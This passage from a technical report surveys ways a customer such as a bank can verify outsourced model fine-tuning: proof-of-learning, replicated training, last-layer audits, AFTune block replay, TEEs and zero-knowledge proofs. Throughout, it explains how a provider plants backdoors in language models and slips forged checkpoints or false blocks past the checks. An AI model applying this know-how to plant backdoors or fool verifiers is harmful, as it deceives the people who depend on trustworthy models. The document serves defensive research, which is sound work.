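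The forger picks some starting weights and places false checkpoints along the line from them to the finished model, so close together that each step is shorter than the tolerance. The forger then alters the training examples until their gradients are almost zero. When a checker repeats the training between two checkpoints, the weights barely move from the first, so they end up within the tolerance of the second.

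Fang and colleagues found that this forgery needs loose verification settings. The experiments had allowed 100 steps between checkpoints and a difference of 10%. When the team reduced these to 10 steps and 1% on CIFAR-100, the attack no longer worked. A bank could also detect the forgery because the altered examples wouldn't match the records it had uploaded.

But Fang and colleagues then built forgeries that worked across different settings and cost a fraction as much as the earlier ones. One weakness they exploited was the rule of checking only the largest changes. A forger who knows this rule can include a few large, genuine updates for the checker to repeat, and put the false ones elsewhere. Another was the fixed tolerance, which is too loose for small steps. They suggested scaling it to the step:

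‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

g is the change in the provider's record, and g′ is the change the checker gets by repeating that part of the training. With α = 1, this rule stopped every forgery known at the time, but there was no proof that it would stop new ones. It still accepts two changes that point almost 60 degrees apart, so a dishonest provider has some room to cheat.

A forger can also keep the weights and change the data in the record, replacing the logged examples with others that produce almost the same update. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) calls this forgeability. Shumailov and colleagues relied on a similar match when they searched for ordinary pictures that imitate a triggered batch. A provider could train on doctored examples and then log genuine ones with nearly the same gradient. If the customer fixes the order of the batches before the run, as Tinker's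 customers do, the provider can't choose which batch to log.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed reducing the computation needed for proof-of-learning and making it resistant to forgery as unsolved problems. It also describes an alternative in which a customer with little computing power questions the provider to test whether the model's loss is close to the best possible. This could expose skipped training, but it would miss a backdoor that hardly affects the loss.

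### Sending the same work to several providers

Jia and colleagues, including two of the researchers behind proof-of-learning, later tried an approach called "Replicate Training To Detect" (RTTD). One main provider carries out the whole run in short stretches and returns the weights after each. For some stretches, chosen at random, the customer also sends the same starting weights, data and instructions to other providers and compares the resulting models. This approach doesn't need a record from the provider or a tolerance set in advance.

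The honest models differ only by chance, so the distances between them are all similar. A model that has learned a backdoor is further from the honest ones. It is also far from other backdoored models, provided each attacker uses a different backdoor. Sixteen models form 120 pairs, and if at least eight providers are honest, at least 28 of those pairs contain two honest models. RTTD sorts the distances and finds the 28 consecutive values with the smallest spread. It then tests statistically whether the main provider's distances belong with them.

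Comparing the weights directly is unsafe because an attacker can plant a backdoor with a low learning rate, which changes the model's behaviour but barely moves its weights. RTTD therefore uses a measure called Zest, which hides parts of some sample inputs, records how each model's answers change and compares these patterns between models.

Jia and colleagues ran 15 versions of their main experiment with small image classifiers. Each version had 16 simulated providers, eight of them malicious, each with its own backdoor. RTTD flagged all 120 malicious providers and wrongly flagged one of the 120 honest ones, about what one would expect from the 1% significance level they used. The abstract gives 99.6% as the share of malicious providers identified, but that is the share of all providers judged correctly (239 of 240). In a smaller test with a language model that sorts news articles, RTTD judged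 all five providers correctly.

The same paper tested Neural Cleanse against an attacker who controls training. When the attacker lowered the learning rate on doctored images to a hundredth of the normal rate, Neural Cleanse missed half of the backdoored models. RTTD with Zest still detected this attack. It also detected attackers who knew which sample inputs Zest would use and trained their backdoored model to imitate an honestly trained one on them.

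A bank may find it hard to meet the assumptions behind these results. RTTD needed about six honest providers to be right more than 95% of the time, whether there were eight providers or 22. A bank with only three providers could send each the same job five times. This worked in a test where one provider was malicious and returned five copies of the same backdoored model, because ten of the 15 models still came from honest providers. If two of the three conspired, RTTD would probably flag the honest one as malicious.

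Providers might also all return the same backdoored model without conspiring, for example if an intruder tampered with a training library they all used. The bank would then find no differences between their models.

The method is cheap only if the bank checks little. If a provider plants a backdoor in a single step, the chance that the bank replicates that step is

m · k / T

where m is the number of replicated stretches, k their length and T the total number of steps. With n providers, replication takes m · k · (n − 1) additional steps. Replicating 10% of a run across eight providers therefore costs 70% more training and catches a one-step backdoor 10% of the time. Jia and colleagues note that the model may forget such a backdoor during later training. A provider that keeps reinforcing it throughout the run would probably be exposed by the first replicated stretch.

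The bank would have to give its loan records to every provider, which would give an intruder more places to steal them from. It would also have to move checkpoints between services. Tinker doesn't export the optimiser's running averages, so the bank might have to reset them at the start of each stretch, which changes the training a little. The method is impossible for a closed model that only one company has.

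RTTD doesn't suit some training jobs. Zest works only for classifiers, and Jia and colleagues knew of no comparable measure for models that generate text. When they raised the learning rate tenfold, the honest models differed so much from one another that RTTD could no longer identify the honest group.

### Rechecking only the last layers

Retraining a language model for even a few steps takes a lot of computation. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) reduces this by repeating one step at a time and updating only the last layers. Its method, Proof-of-Training-Steps (PoTS), lets an auditor check a trainer's work. For example, a supervisor could check the work of a developer on the team whom they don't fully trust.

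After a step, the trainer hands over the new weights, the batch and the settings. The auditor runs the batch through the old model, updates only the final layer or the last few, and measures how far the result is from the trainer's version. The comparison remains valid with the earlier layers frozen because a training step computes all its gradients from the same old weights. The auditor sets the tolerance by measuring how much honest steps vary when repeated. In one model, checking took about a third as long as training.

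Seddik and colleagues planted backdoors in four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The backdoors made a model either refuse ordinary requests or comply with harmful ones, and the share of doctored examples in a batch varied. When 25% of the examples in a batch were doctored, the refusal backdoor worked on 69% to 88% of triggered requests, depending on the model.

With 10% doctored examples, the final layer alone differed clearly from the honest version in most of the models. The exception was Llama 3.2, whose final layer didn't differ clearly until half the batch was doctored. Llama was also the easiest to attack with few doctored examples. At 10%, its refusal backdoor worked 56% of the time, plus or minus 31 points. Checking a few more layers caught most of what the final layer missed.

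The trainer could also secretly run extra steps before reporting. Three hidden steps on doctored data moved the weights more than three times as far as one did, so the auditor could detect them easily. However, the auditor becomes less accurate if it repeats several steps in a row, because its frozen early layers are out of date by the second step and the error grows from there.

The PoTS auditor never compares the early layers, so a trainer who knew this could update the last layers honestly and train the rest on doctored data. The experiments used ordinary attacks that change every layer, so they don't show how well PoTS would do against such a trainer.

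The method also fits poorly with the services a bank is likely to use. Adapters often leave the final layer unchanged, so the auditor may have nothing to compare. The auditor also needs the same type of hardware as the trainer, and enough of it to run the whole model. A bank could hire an outside auditor, but the provider would have to give that auditor the weights.

### Dividing the run into blocks

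AFTune, published by Jin and colleagues in March 2026, lets a customer check a closed model without seeing its weights. It divides the run into blocks by layer and by training step. One block might cover four adjacent layers over eight steps. To repeat a block, a checker needs only what enters and leaves it: the signals from the neighbouring layers, the gradients coming back, and the weights and optimiser state at the start and end.

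The provider trains on its normal machines, stores these boundary values and sends their hashes to the customer as commitments. After training, the customer picks some blocks. A TEE on the provider's side loads each one, checks the stored values against the hashes, recomputes the block and reports whether the results match the stored values within a tolerance. One block fits into the TEE's memory even if the whole model doesn't.

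The provider computes these hashes itself, but each block's inputs are its neighbours' outputs, and the provider can't freely choose the values at either end of the chain. One end is the base model, whose hash the provider must publish before it signs a contract with the customer. The other end is the customer's own records and labels, which the customer can hash. A false result must therefore enter the chain in some block, and recomputing that block reveals it.

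Jin and colleagues measured the cost on batches of 2,048 training examples:

| Model | Block size (layers × steps) | Extra training time | Storage | TEE time per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 2 × 4 | 28% | 304 GB | 30 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 16 | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 × 4 | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 8 | 21% | 146 GB | 48 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 16 | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |
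| DINOv2-Giant (images) | 8 × 8 | 44% | 19 GB | 26 s |
| ViT-Large (images) | 16 × 8 | 31% | 3 GB | 15 s |

For comparison, training ViT-Large, the smallest model, entirely inside the TEE took about 31 times as long as normal training. The language models have 14 billion and 8 billion weights, so the results don't show how AFTune would perform on a model spread over hundreds of processors, although the relative slowdown shrank as models grew.

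The figures in the table are for a simple optimiser that stores little besides the weights. With AdamW, which keeps running averages for every weight, the extra training time for Llama rose from 21% to 33% and storage from 146 to 207 GB. Training an adapter for the same model took about 16% extra time and 115 GB of storage.

Storage may be the bigger obstacle. A bank that trains an adapter on 100,000 applications for three epochs processes 300,000 examples. If the applications were as long as the conversations in the experiment, the provider would have to keep about 17 terabytes until the bank finished checking.

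In these tests, the tolerance left little room for tampering, because planting a backdoor by changing the weights directly took changes orders of magnitude larger than the differences between honest computations. But this compares a single change with the error in a single block. The test runs had only 128 steps, or 16 blocks of eight steps each, so even an attacker who used the full tolerance in every block couldn't have changed the weights much. Over thousands of blocks, small deviations could add up to more.

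AFTune can also check the answers a model gives after training, which matters if the provider might serve a different model from the one it trained. The check has to tolerate numerical errors from honest computation, but in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, these were sometimes as large as the changes an attacker needed to alter an answer. Jin and colleagues recommend using at least 32-bit numbers for this check.

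### How many blocks to check

If a share f of the blocks is false and the customer checks n at random, the chance of finding at least one false block is about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the blocks have been altered, checking 300 at random gives a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of catching at least one of them. If only one block in 10,000 has been altered, the same 300 checks have about a 3% chance of catching it. The bank would need to check 9,500 of the 10,000 blocks to raise that chance to 95%.

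Skipped work is therefore easy to catch. A provider that skips a quarter of the steps falsifies a quarter of the blocks, and ten random checks would expose it about 94% of the time.

The customer must choose which blocks to check after the provider has committed to them, and in a way the provider can't predict. Jin and colleagues recommend waiting until training is finished, because a provider that sees early checks might learn which parts the customer tends not to check. Proof-of-learning's rule of checking the largest changes also let the provider predict which parts would go unchecked.

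### Whether a backdoor fits into a few blocks

In the loan example, with batches of 16 applications, the run takes 18,750 steps. If each block covers four layers over eight steps, training a 32-layer model such as Llama-3.1-8B involves about 18,750 blocks. Checking 300 of them would take four hours of TEE time, which several TEEs could share.

Tan and colleagues needed about 50 doctored examples to plant a backdoor. These fit into four batches, which is within the eight steps that a single block covers. A provider can train on doctored applications while committing to the bank's genuine ones, but then rerunning the block with the first layers won't give the committed result. The blocks with later layers will pass, because they correctly process the false signals they receive. One false block among 18,750 would escape 300 random checks more than 98% of the time.

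Such a concentrated attack might not work, since the model may later forget what it learned in only a few steps. Seddik and colleagues' experiments with single steps suggest that one doctored batch can be enough to teach a crude behaviour such as refusing requests. Teaching a model to approve loans because of three pairs of digits is probably harder.

False applications have to enter the training run through the first layers, so the bank knows where to check. Jin and colleagues calculated the chance of detecting an attack in a run where 10% of the examples were doctored. Checking 20% of all blocks at random would expose the attack 36% of the time, while half as many checks, all on blocks containing the first layers, would expose it 98% of the time.

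In the loan example, there are about 2,350 such blocks, and checking them all would take roughly 31 hours of TEE time. If the provider changed only the labels or the loss function, the error would appear in the blocks with the last layers, so the bank should check those too. Together, these checks would make it very hard for the provider to falsify records without being caught.

Direct edits to the weights are harder to find, because they can happen in any layer at any moment. Jin and colleagues tested two published attacks, BadEdit and Concept-ROT, which plant a backdoor by editing four layers in the middle of the model. Checking the affected blocks clearly revealed both attacks, but only two blocks were affected. They calculate that if a provider changes a tenth of the weights at one moment, a customer who checks half of all the blocks has only a 50% chance of catching the change.

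A useful backdoor can therefore fit into one or two blocks. The bank can make the attack harder by always checking the final steps, since an earlier edit has to survive the rest of the training, but *Sleeper Agents* suggests that some backdoors would. To be certain, the bank would have to check every block, which in the loan example takes about 250 hours of TEE time, or five hours with 50 TEEs working in parallel. That might be worth paying for if the model decides on thousands of loans.

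Partial checks mainly deter a provider that cheats often, since an employee who needs to tamper only once may accept the risk.

### What a faithful repeat leaves open

A checker who repeats a step starts from the same data and settings as the provider, so a flaw in those affects both results. If someone slipped false records into the bank's files before the upload, the hashes would match and every block would pass. AFTune would show only that the provider trained faithfully on the poisoned data. The bank has to protect its files by other means.

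A published hash of the base model shows that the provider started from the model it announced, and makes it hard to prepare a special version for one customer, but it doesn't show that the announced model was clean. Proof-of-learning proposes requiring a separate proof for the starting model, and another for the model before that. The longer the chain, the more often an honest one fails. If honest trainers pass each check 95% of the time, an honest chain of three passes only about 86% of the time. Most public models have no such proofs anyway.

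Repeating the steps also doesn't show that the starting weights were random. Proof-of-learning's statistical test checks the overall distribution of the numbers in a layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues' tampered numbers look normal to anyone who doesn't know the secret direction. This is a reason for the customer to supply the random numbers.

The training recipe itself may contain the attack. AFTune assumes that the customer sets the data and the settings, but a customer of a closed service may leave most settings to the provider and never see the training code. If that code contained a loss function like Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's, which adds triggered copies of the records to every batch, the TEE would compute the same loss and report a match. Before relying on any of these checks, the bank would need someone independent to read the code that defines a correct step.

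## Protected hardware and cryptographic proofs of training

A bank that replays only a sample of training steps can miss a change the provider made in a single step. Two other methods cover every step. The provider can train the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), where it can't read the records or alter the program. Or it can train on ordinary machines and supply a zero-knowledge proof that it carried out each step correctly. TEEs are now fast enough for fairly large models. Proofs require the bank to trust fewer parties, but for large language models they can take about a thousand times as long as the training.

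### A training run inside a TEE

The bank and the provider agree on a training program, and the bank computes its hash. The bank encrypts its loan records, uploads them and keeps the key. The provider then starts the program inside a TEE. The processor hashes the loaded program, a step called measurement, and signs the hash with a key that the chip maker vouches for. If the signature is valid and the hash matches the bank's, the bank sends the decryption key over a connection that ends inside the TEE.

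Training then runs as usual, but the records are readable only inside the TEE. The program also draws the random numbers there, so the provider can't tamper with them. When training ends, the program hashes the finished weights and has the processor sign a second statement containing that hash. Attestation reports from Intel and AMD processors have room for 64 bytes of such data, enough for one hash of the weights and another of a list naming the records, base model and settings. The bank can then check that the model it receives came out of the agreed run.

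If the provider had changed the program beforehand, the hash would not have matched and the bank would not have released its key. An intruder who copied the provider's storage, as happened at Fireworks, would get only encrypted records.

*Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (Chen, Dethise and colleagues, 2024) describes Citadel++, a system that follows most of these steps for several data owners at once. Suppose three banks want to train a shared loan model using a software company's secret code. All four encrypt their data or code and upload it. They check the attestation of a key distribution service, which runs in its own TEE, and then give it their keys. Before training, this service attests each component of the system, confirms that it has the agreed configuration and releases the keys. It then discards its own copies, so nobody can start a second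 run on the same records without asking the banks again.

The banks can't read the software company's code, which might send their records elsewhere. Citadel++ therefore runs the code that handles records in a sandbox, where it can communicate only with the system's own open-source code. At each step, the sandboxed code gets a clean file system and only the records it needs, so it can't accumulate records from one step to the next.

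The code might also hide information about applicants in the gradients. To limit this, each bank's TEE adds a random mask to its gradient before passing it on:

(g₁ + m₁) + (g₂ + m₂) + (g₃ + m₃) = g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + ξ

Here g₁ to g₃ are the banks' gradients, m₁ to m₃ are the masks, and ξ is the small amount of noise left when the masks are added. Suppose the gradients for one weight are 2, 3 and 4, and the masks are 50, −80 and 30.5. The masked values are 52, −77 and 34.5, and each alone reveals almost nothing. Their total is 9.5, which is the true total of 9 plus 0.5 of noise. This noise limits what anyone can learn from the total about a single applicant.

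None of this stops the secret code from planting a backdoor. As with replay, a bank that worries about backdoors needs someone it trusts to read the training code. The bank would also have to ask for a signature on the finished model, because the Citadel++ workflow doesn't include one.

### What the measurement covers

A TEE that protects a whole virtual machine normally measures only the machine's initial memory, which usually contains just the firmware, the program that starts everything else. The firmware then loads the operating system, and whoever controls the machine can log in and install more software without changing the attestation report, so a dishonest provider could pass the check and then swap the training program.

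Chen and colleagues closed this gap. They put hashes of the operating system's core, its first files and its start-up options into the firmware, so the signed measurement covers those too. The attestation report also includes the hash of a policy that blocks remote logins and lists the expected hashes for the software package that runs the training. The operating system checks every piece it reads from that package against these hashes. A bank that is offered "confidential training" should ask how much of this the attestation report covers, because the hardware alone doesn't guarantee these protections.

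Even a complete measurement only identifies the code, so someone still has to check that the code is sound. Training programs rely on large libraries, and a flaw like the one in Nvidia's NeMo could let a doctored model file take over the program after it has passed attestation. Attestation also complicates updates. Thinking Machines Lab updates Tinker without pausing customers' runs, but in an attested service every update to the measured software would change the hash, and customers would have to approve the new version before releasing their keys.

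### The cost on graphics processors

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer language model, and found that the sandbox added 3.6% to the time per step. Moving the work from 12 processor cores to an Nvidia H100 graphics processor (GPU) in protected mode made the gradient calculation about 16 times faster. But this was a small model on a single GPU, and larger jobs need several.

Nvidia's protected mode encrypts data whenever it travels between chips. This hardly affects the calculations inside a GPU, but it slows down the exchange of gradients. In a common arrangement, every GPU holds a copy of the model, works on different examples and passes pieces of its gradient around a ring until all copies have the total. With n GPUs and k such exchanges per training step, each GPU has to encrypt or decrypt data

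4k(n − 1)

times per step. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, counted 142 exchanges for GPT-2 XL, an older language model, which makes 1,704 operations on four GPUs. They found that protection made training on four GPUs 8.7 times slower on average across six models and 41.6 times slower for GPT-2 XL. Sending fewer, larger pieces reduced the slowdown for GPT-2 XL to about three times.

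However, Lee and colleagues had to emulate the protection with their own encryption programs, because Nvidia had not yet released the software for protecting several GPUs together. Their emulation differed from a real H100 by only 1.3% for language models, but that test used a single GPU, so it didn't include the exchanges between GPUs that caused most of the slowdown.

Measured slowdowns are much smaller on newer hardware. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained models on eight Nvidia B200s with the protection on and off. A model with 41 billion weights took 13% longer to train with protection, or 24% longer when it used 8-bit numbers. A model that uses only some of its roughly 43 billion weights for each token took 11% longer.

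Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in reporting a small slowdown. They tested only one machine and didn't measure the time needed for attestation and start-up. The slowdown could be much larger when training runs across several machines, because the protected mode blocks the usual direct route between a GPU and the network, and data has to go through the main processors instead.

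Jin and colleagues designed AFTune to replay samples partly because they considered it impractical to train large models entirely inside TEEs, which would have to hold the whole model. The B200 results weaken that argument for models that fit on one machine. Eight B200s together have almost 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, while fully training an eight-billion-weight model takes very roughly 130 gigabytes, plus temporary data. The argument still holds for models spread over many machines and for training chips without a TEE.

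### Whom the bank still has to trust

With protected hardware, the bank has to trust the chip makers, usually Intel or AMD for the main processor and Nvidia for the GPUs. If one of them lost control of its signing keys, a thief could sign false measurements. The bank may also use an outside service to check attestation reports. Chip makers and cloud companies both run such services, but a bank that relies on its cloud company's service is trusting the company it wants to check.

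In 2025 researchers published several physical attacks on protected hardware, and Intel and AMD generally replied that their products aren't designed to withstand someone with physical access to the machine. That is a serious limitation for outsourced training, because a provider that owns its machines always has such access. If the provider rents them from a large cloud company, the two would probably have to conspire to carry out a physical attack. Protected hardware is a better defence against an employee or intruder who has stolen passwords but can't enter the building.

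Chen and colleagues also leave out attacks that infer secrets from timing or memory access patterns. These attacks mainly threaten the secrecy of the records, so a bank that cares more about backdoors might accept the risk.

### Proving one training step

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on special hardware. The provider commits to the batch and to the weights before and after a training step. It then proves that applying the agreed step to that batch turns the old weights into the new ones.

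The proof has three parts. The first shows that the model's answers follow from the old weights and the batch, the second that the gradient follows from those answers and the correct labels, and the third that the new weights follow from the gradient. If the provider added invented applications to the batch, it would have practically no chance of producing a valid proof for the bank's own batch.

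Most of the work in a training step consists of multiplying matrices, and checking a product takes much less work than computing it. Suppose the provider claims that

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8) and AB = (19 22; 43 50)

where a semicolon starts a new row. The checker picks a random list of numbers, say r = (1, 10), and multiplies it by B to get (65, 87). Multiplying that by A gives (239, 543). The claimed product times r also gives (239, 543), so the claim passes. If the provider had written 23 instead of 22, the last calculation would have given 249 instead of 239. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this check takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion for the full product by the standard method.

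Proof systems use a more elaborate random check called the sumcheck protocol, which can work with commitments, so the customer never sees the matrices. For operations that aren't simple arithmetic, such as the softmax function, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, the provider proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits each softmax input into five parts so that tables of 65,536 entries are enough.

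These proof systems calculate with whole numbers, so the result is the same on any chip. The customer therefore doesn't need the tolerance that replay requires, which a dishonest provider could use to hide small changes. But the proof covers only the whole-number version of the run, so the provider has to deliver the weights from that version.

A zero-knowledge proof of training keeps the bank's records secret from whoever checks the proof, but not from the provider, which needs them for training. A TEE can protect the records from the provider.

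### From one step to the whole run

Each step starts from the weights committed at the end of the previous step, so the step proofs form a chain from the base model to the finished one. Leaving out or replacing a step would break the chain. The customer also has to check that each step used the right batch, learning rate and loss. Otherwise the provider could train on the wrong data and still produce a valid proof.

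Newer systems combine the proofs for individual training steps, so the customer doesn't have to check thousands of them one by one. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas et al., 2024) presents Kaizen, which uses a technique called incrementally verifiable computation. Each new proof shows that the latest step is correct and that the provider had a valid proof for everything before it, so the customer needs to check only the last one.

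*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a preprint unrelated to the similarly named vTune paper, describes a system that combines proofs in layers. Each training step has a proof of about 220 kilobytes. The system merges the proofs for 10,000 steps, which total 2.2 gigabytes, into one of 2.6 megabytes. The final proof for the run takes up 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in 0.18 seconds. Even for a long run, producing the proofs takes much more computation than checking them.

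### How long the proofs take

Early systems worked only for small networks. *zkDL* (2023) could prove an update in less than a second for an eight-layer network with 10 million weights. Kaizen took about 15 minutes per training step for a simplified version of VGG-11, an image classifier, also with about 10 million weights. Without a proof, a training step for a model of that size takes a small fraction of a second.

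Liao and colleagues' system, also called VeriLoRA, handles much larger language models because it proves only the training of small added matrices, the kind of adapter that Tinker trains. It adapts only one large matrix in each layer. But the proof still has to cover the calculation through the whole model, forwards and backwards, so the computation it needs grows with the size of the base model.

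For a batch of one example, proving took 122 seconds with a Llama model that has 3 billion weights, and creating the commitments took another 156 seconds. The commitments came to 136 megabytes, and checking the proofs took 1.9 seconds. With OPT-13B, which has 13 billion weights, proving took 249 seconds and creating the commitments another 554. Those commitments came to 233 megabytes, and checking the proofs took 3.7 seconds.

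A rough calculation gives the ordinary training time for comparison. Training an adapter takes about four arithmetic operations per weight for each token. For 13 billion weights and an example of 2,048 tokens, that is

4 × 13,000,000,000 × 2,048 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁴

operations, which the A100 processor used in the experiment can do in about 0.7 seconds at half its top speed. Proofs and commitments together took 803 seconds, more than 1,000 times as long. With shorter examples, the ratio would be even higher.

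Training the bank's loan model uses each of its 100,000 records three times, for a total of 300,000 examples. If time and storage grew in proportion to the number of examples, one A100 would need over two and a half years to prove the run for the three-billion-weight model. A thousand A100s could do it in about a day by proving different steps at the same time. The commitments would fill about 41 terabytes, and checking the proofs individually would take six and a half days.

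*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports much shorter proving times. With adapter matrices of rank 8, proving a step of 2,048 tokens took 16.8 seconds. If each loan application were 128 tokens long, a batch of 16 would fill one step, and proving all 18,750 steps would take about three and a half days on one machine. Both systems prove only the training of adapters, so that restriction doesn't explain the difference. Someone would have to test both on the same model and hardware before a bank could rely on the lower figure.

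Proofs are much more practical for simple models. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) cites a 2023 system for logistic regression, a standard method for loan decisions that adds up weighted facts about the applicant. One pass over 262,144 records with 1,024 numbers each took 72 seconds, including the proof, and the proof was 350 megabytes. The bank could use this system, but it could also train such a model on a laptop and wouldn't need a provider. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) notes that the 2023 system doesn't address the scale of deep networks.

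### Proving the result instead of the run

Some newer systems avoid most of the computation by proving a property of the finished model instead. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to its finished weights before the customer reveals the test examples, then proves what score the committed model gets on them. The provider can't train on the test examples or swap in a better model after seeing them, and the weights stay secret.

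The time needed doesn't depend on how long the training took. For text of 512 tokens, the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second. These times cover only the main operations in the model, so a complete proof would probably take longer. The proof also uses a copy of the weights converted to whole numbers, and the bank would need to know that the provider is serving the same model.

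The proof doesn't show how the provider trained the model, even though the system's full name includes "proof of training". The provider could train on invented applications or use the wrong loss and still prove an excellent score. The method does make the bank's held-out test harder to cheat. It can also show that the tuned model does better than the base model, which would expose a provider that skipped the fine-tuning. But like any held-out test, it would almost certainly miss a backdoor.

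*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to prove that a model is close to the best possible one for the committed data. This could be a stronger check for simple models. A common form of logistic regression has a single best set of weights, so a model very close to it leaves little room for a backdoor, whatever data order or random numbers the provider used. Deep networks have many good sets of weights, some of which could contain a backdoor.

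### How the methods compare

The table uses AFTune as its example of sampled replay because RTTD and PoTS require the customer or provider to share the weights with others. AFTune reruns its blocks inside a TEE, so a successful attack on the TEE would also undermine this check.

| Method | Who or what the customer must trust | Added cost | Largest model shown | Can the weights stay secret? | Harms covered |
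|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run in a TEE | Chip makers, the measured code and anyone with physical access | 11–24% more time on eight GPUs (Asad and Grunseid) | About 43 billion weights | Yes, even from the provider | Any departure from the measured program, and theft of the records |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | The cryptography and the agreed description of a correct step | Roughly 1,000 times the training time (Liao and colleagues) | 13 billion weights, adapters only, one example at a time | Yes, from the customer | Any departure from the agreed steps, but not theft of the records |
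| Zero-knowledge proof of a test score | The cryptography and the customer's choice of test | 41–131 seconds for the main operations (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion weights | Yes, from the customer | False scores and poor results on the test |
| Sampled replay (AFTune) | The chip maker and the code that defines a correct step | 11–44% more training time, plus storage and checking (Jin and colleagues) | 14 billion weights | Yes, from the customer | Changes in the blocks the customer checks |

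For most language models, the choice is between protected hardware and replay. Protected hardware covers the whole run and hides the records, but the provider has to train on machines that support it. Replay works with ordinary GPUs and suits a customer who mainly worries that the provider will skip work. A customer who can't trust any chip maker has to use cryptographic proofs, which for now are practical only for small models, or for adapters if the customer has a very large budget.

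None of the four methods protects the bank if its own records were already poisoned or the agreed base model contained a backdoor.

### What customers can get today

Customers can't add these protections on their own. Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 defences for language-model services and found that none of the cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider worked unless the provider cooperated. Neither Tinker nor OpenAI's fine-tuning service appears to offer an attested training run, a proof of training or replay on request.

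Some commercial products use part of the approach. According to Chen and colleagues, AWS Clean Rooms ML and Snowflake Data Clean Rooms use TEEs to protect companies' private data and models. This helps with secrecy, but it doesn't by itself give the customer evidence of how a model was trained.

A bank could also rent protected machines and run the training itself. Lee and colleagues report that Microsoft's Azure offers virtual machines with protected Nvidia GPUs, and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites similar machines with H100s at Google Cloud. The bank would install its own training program, check the machine's attestation and release its own key. It would need skilled staff to write the program and make sure the measurement covers all of it, which is much of the work it wanted a provider to do.
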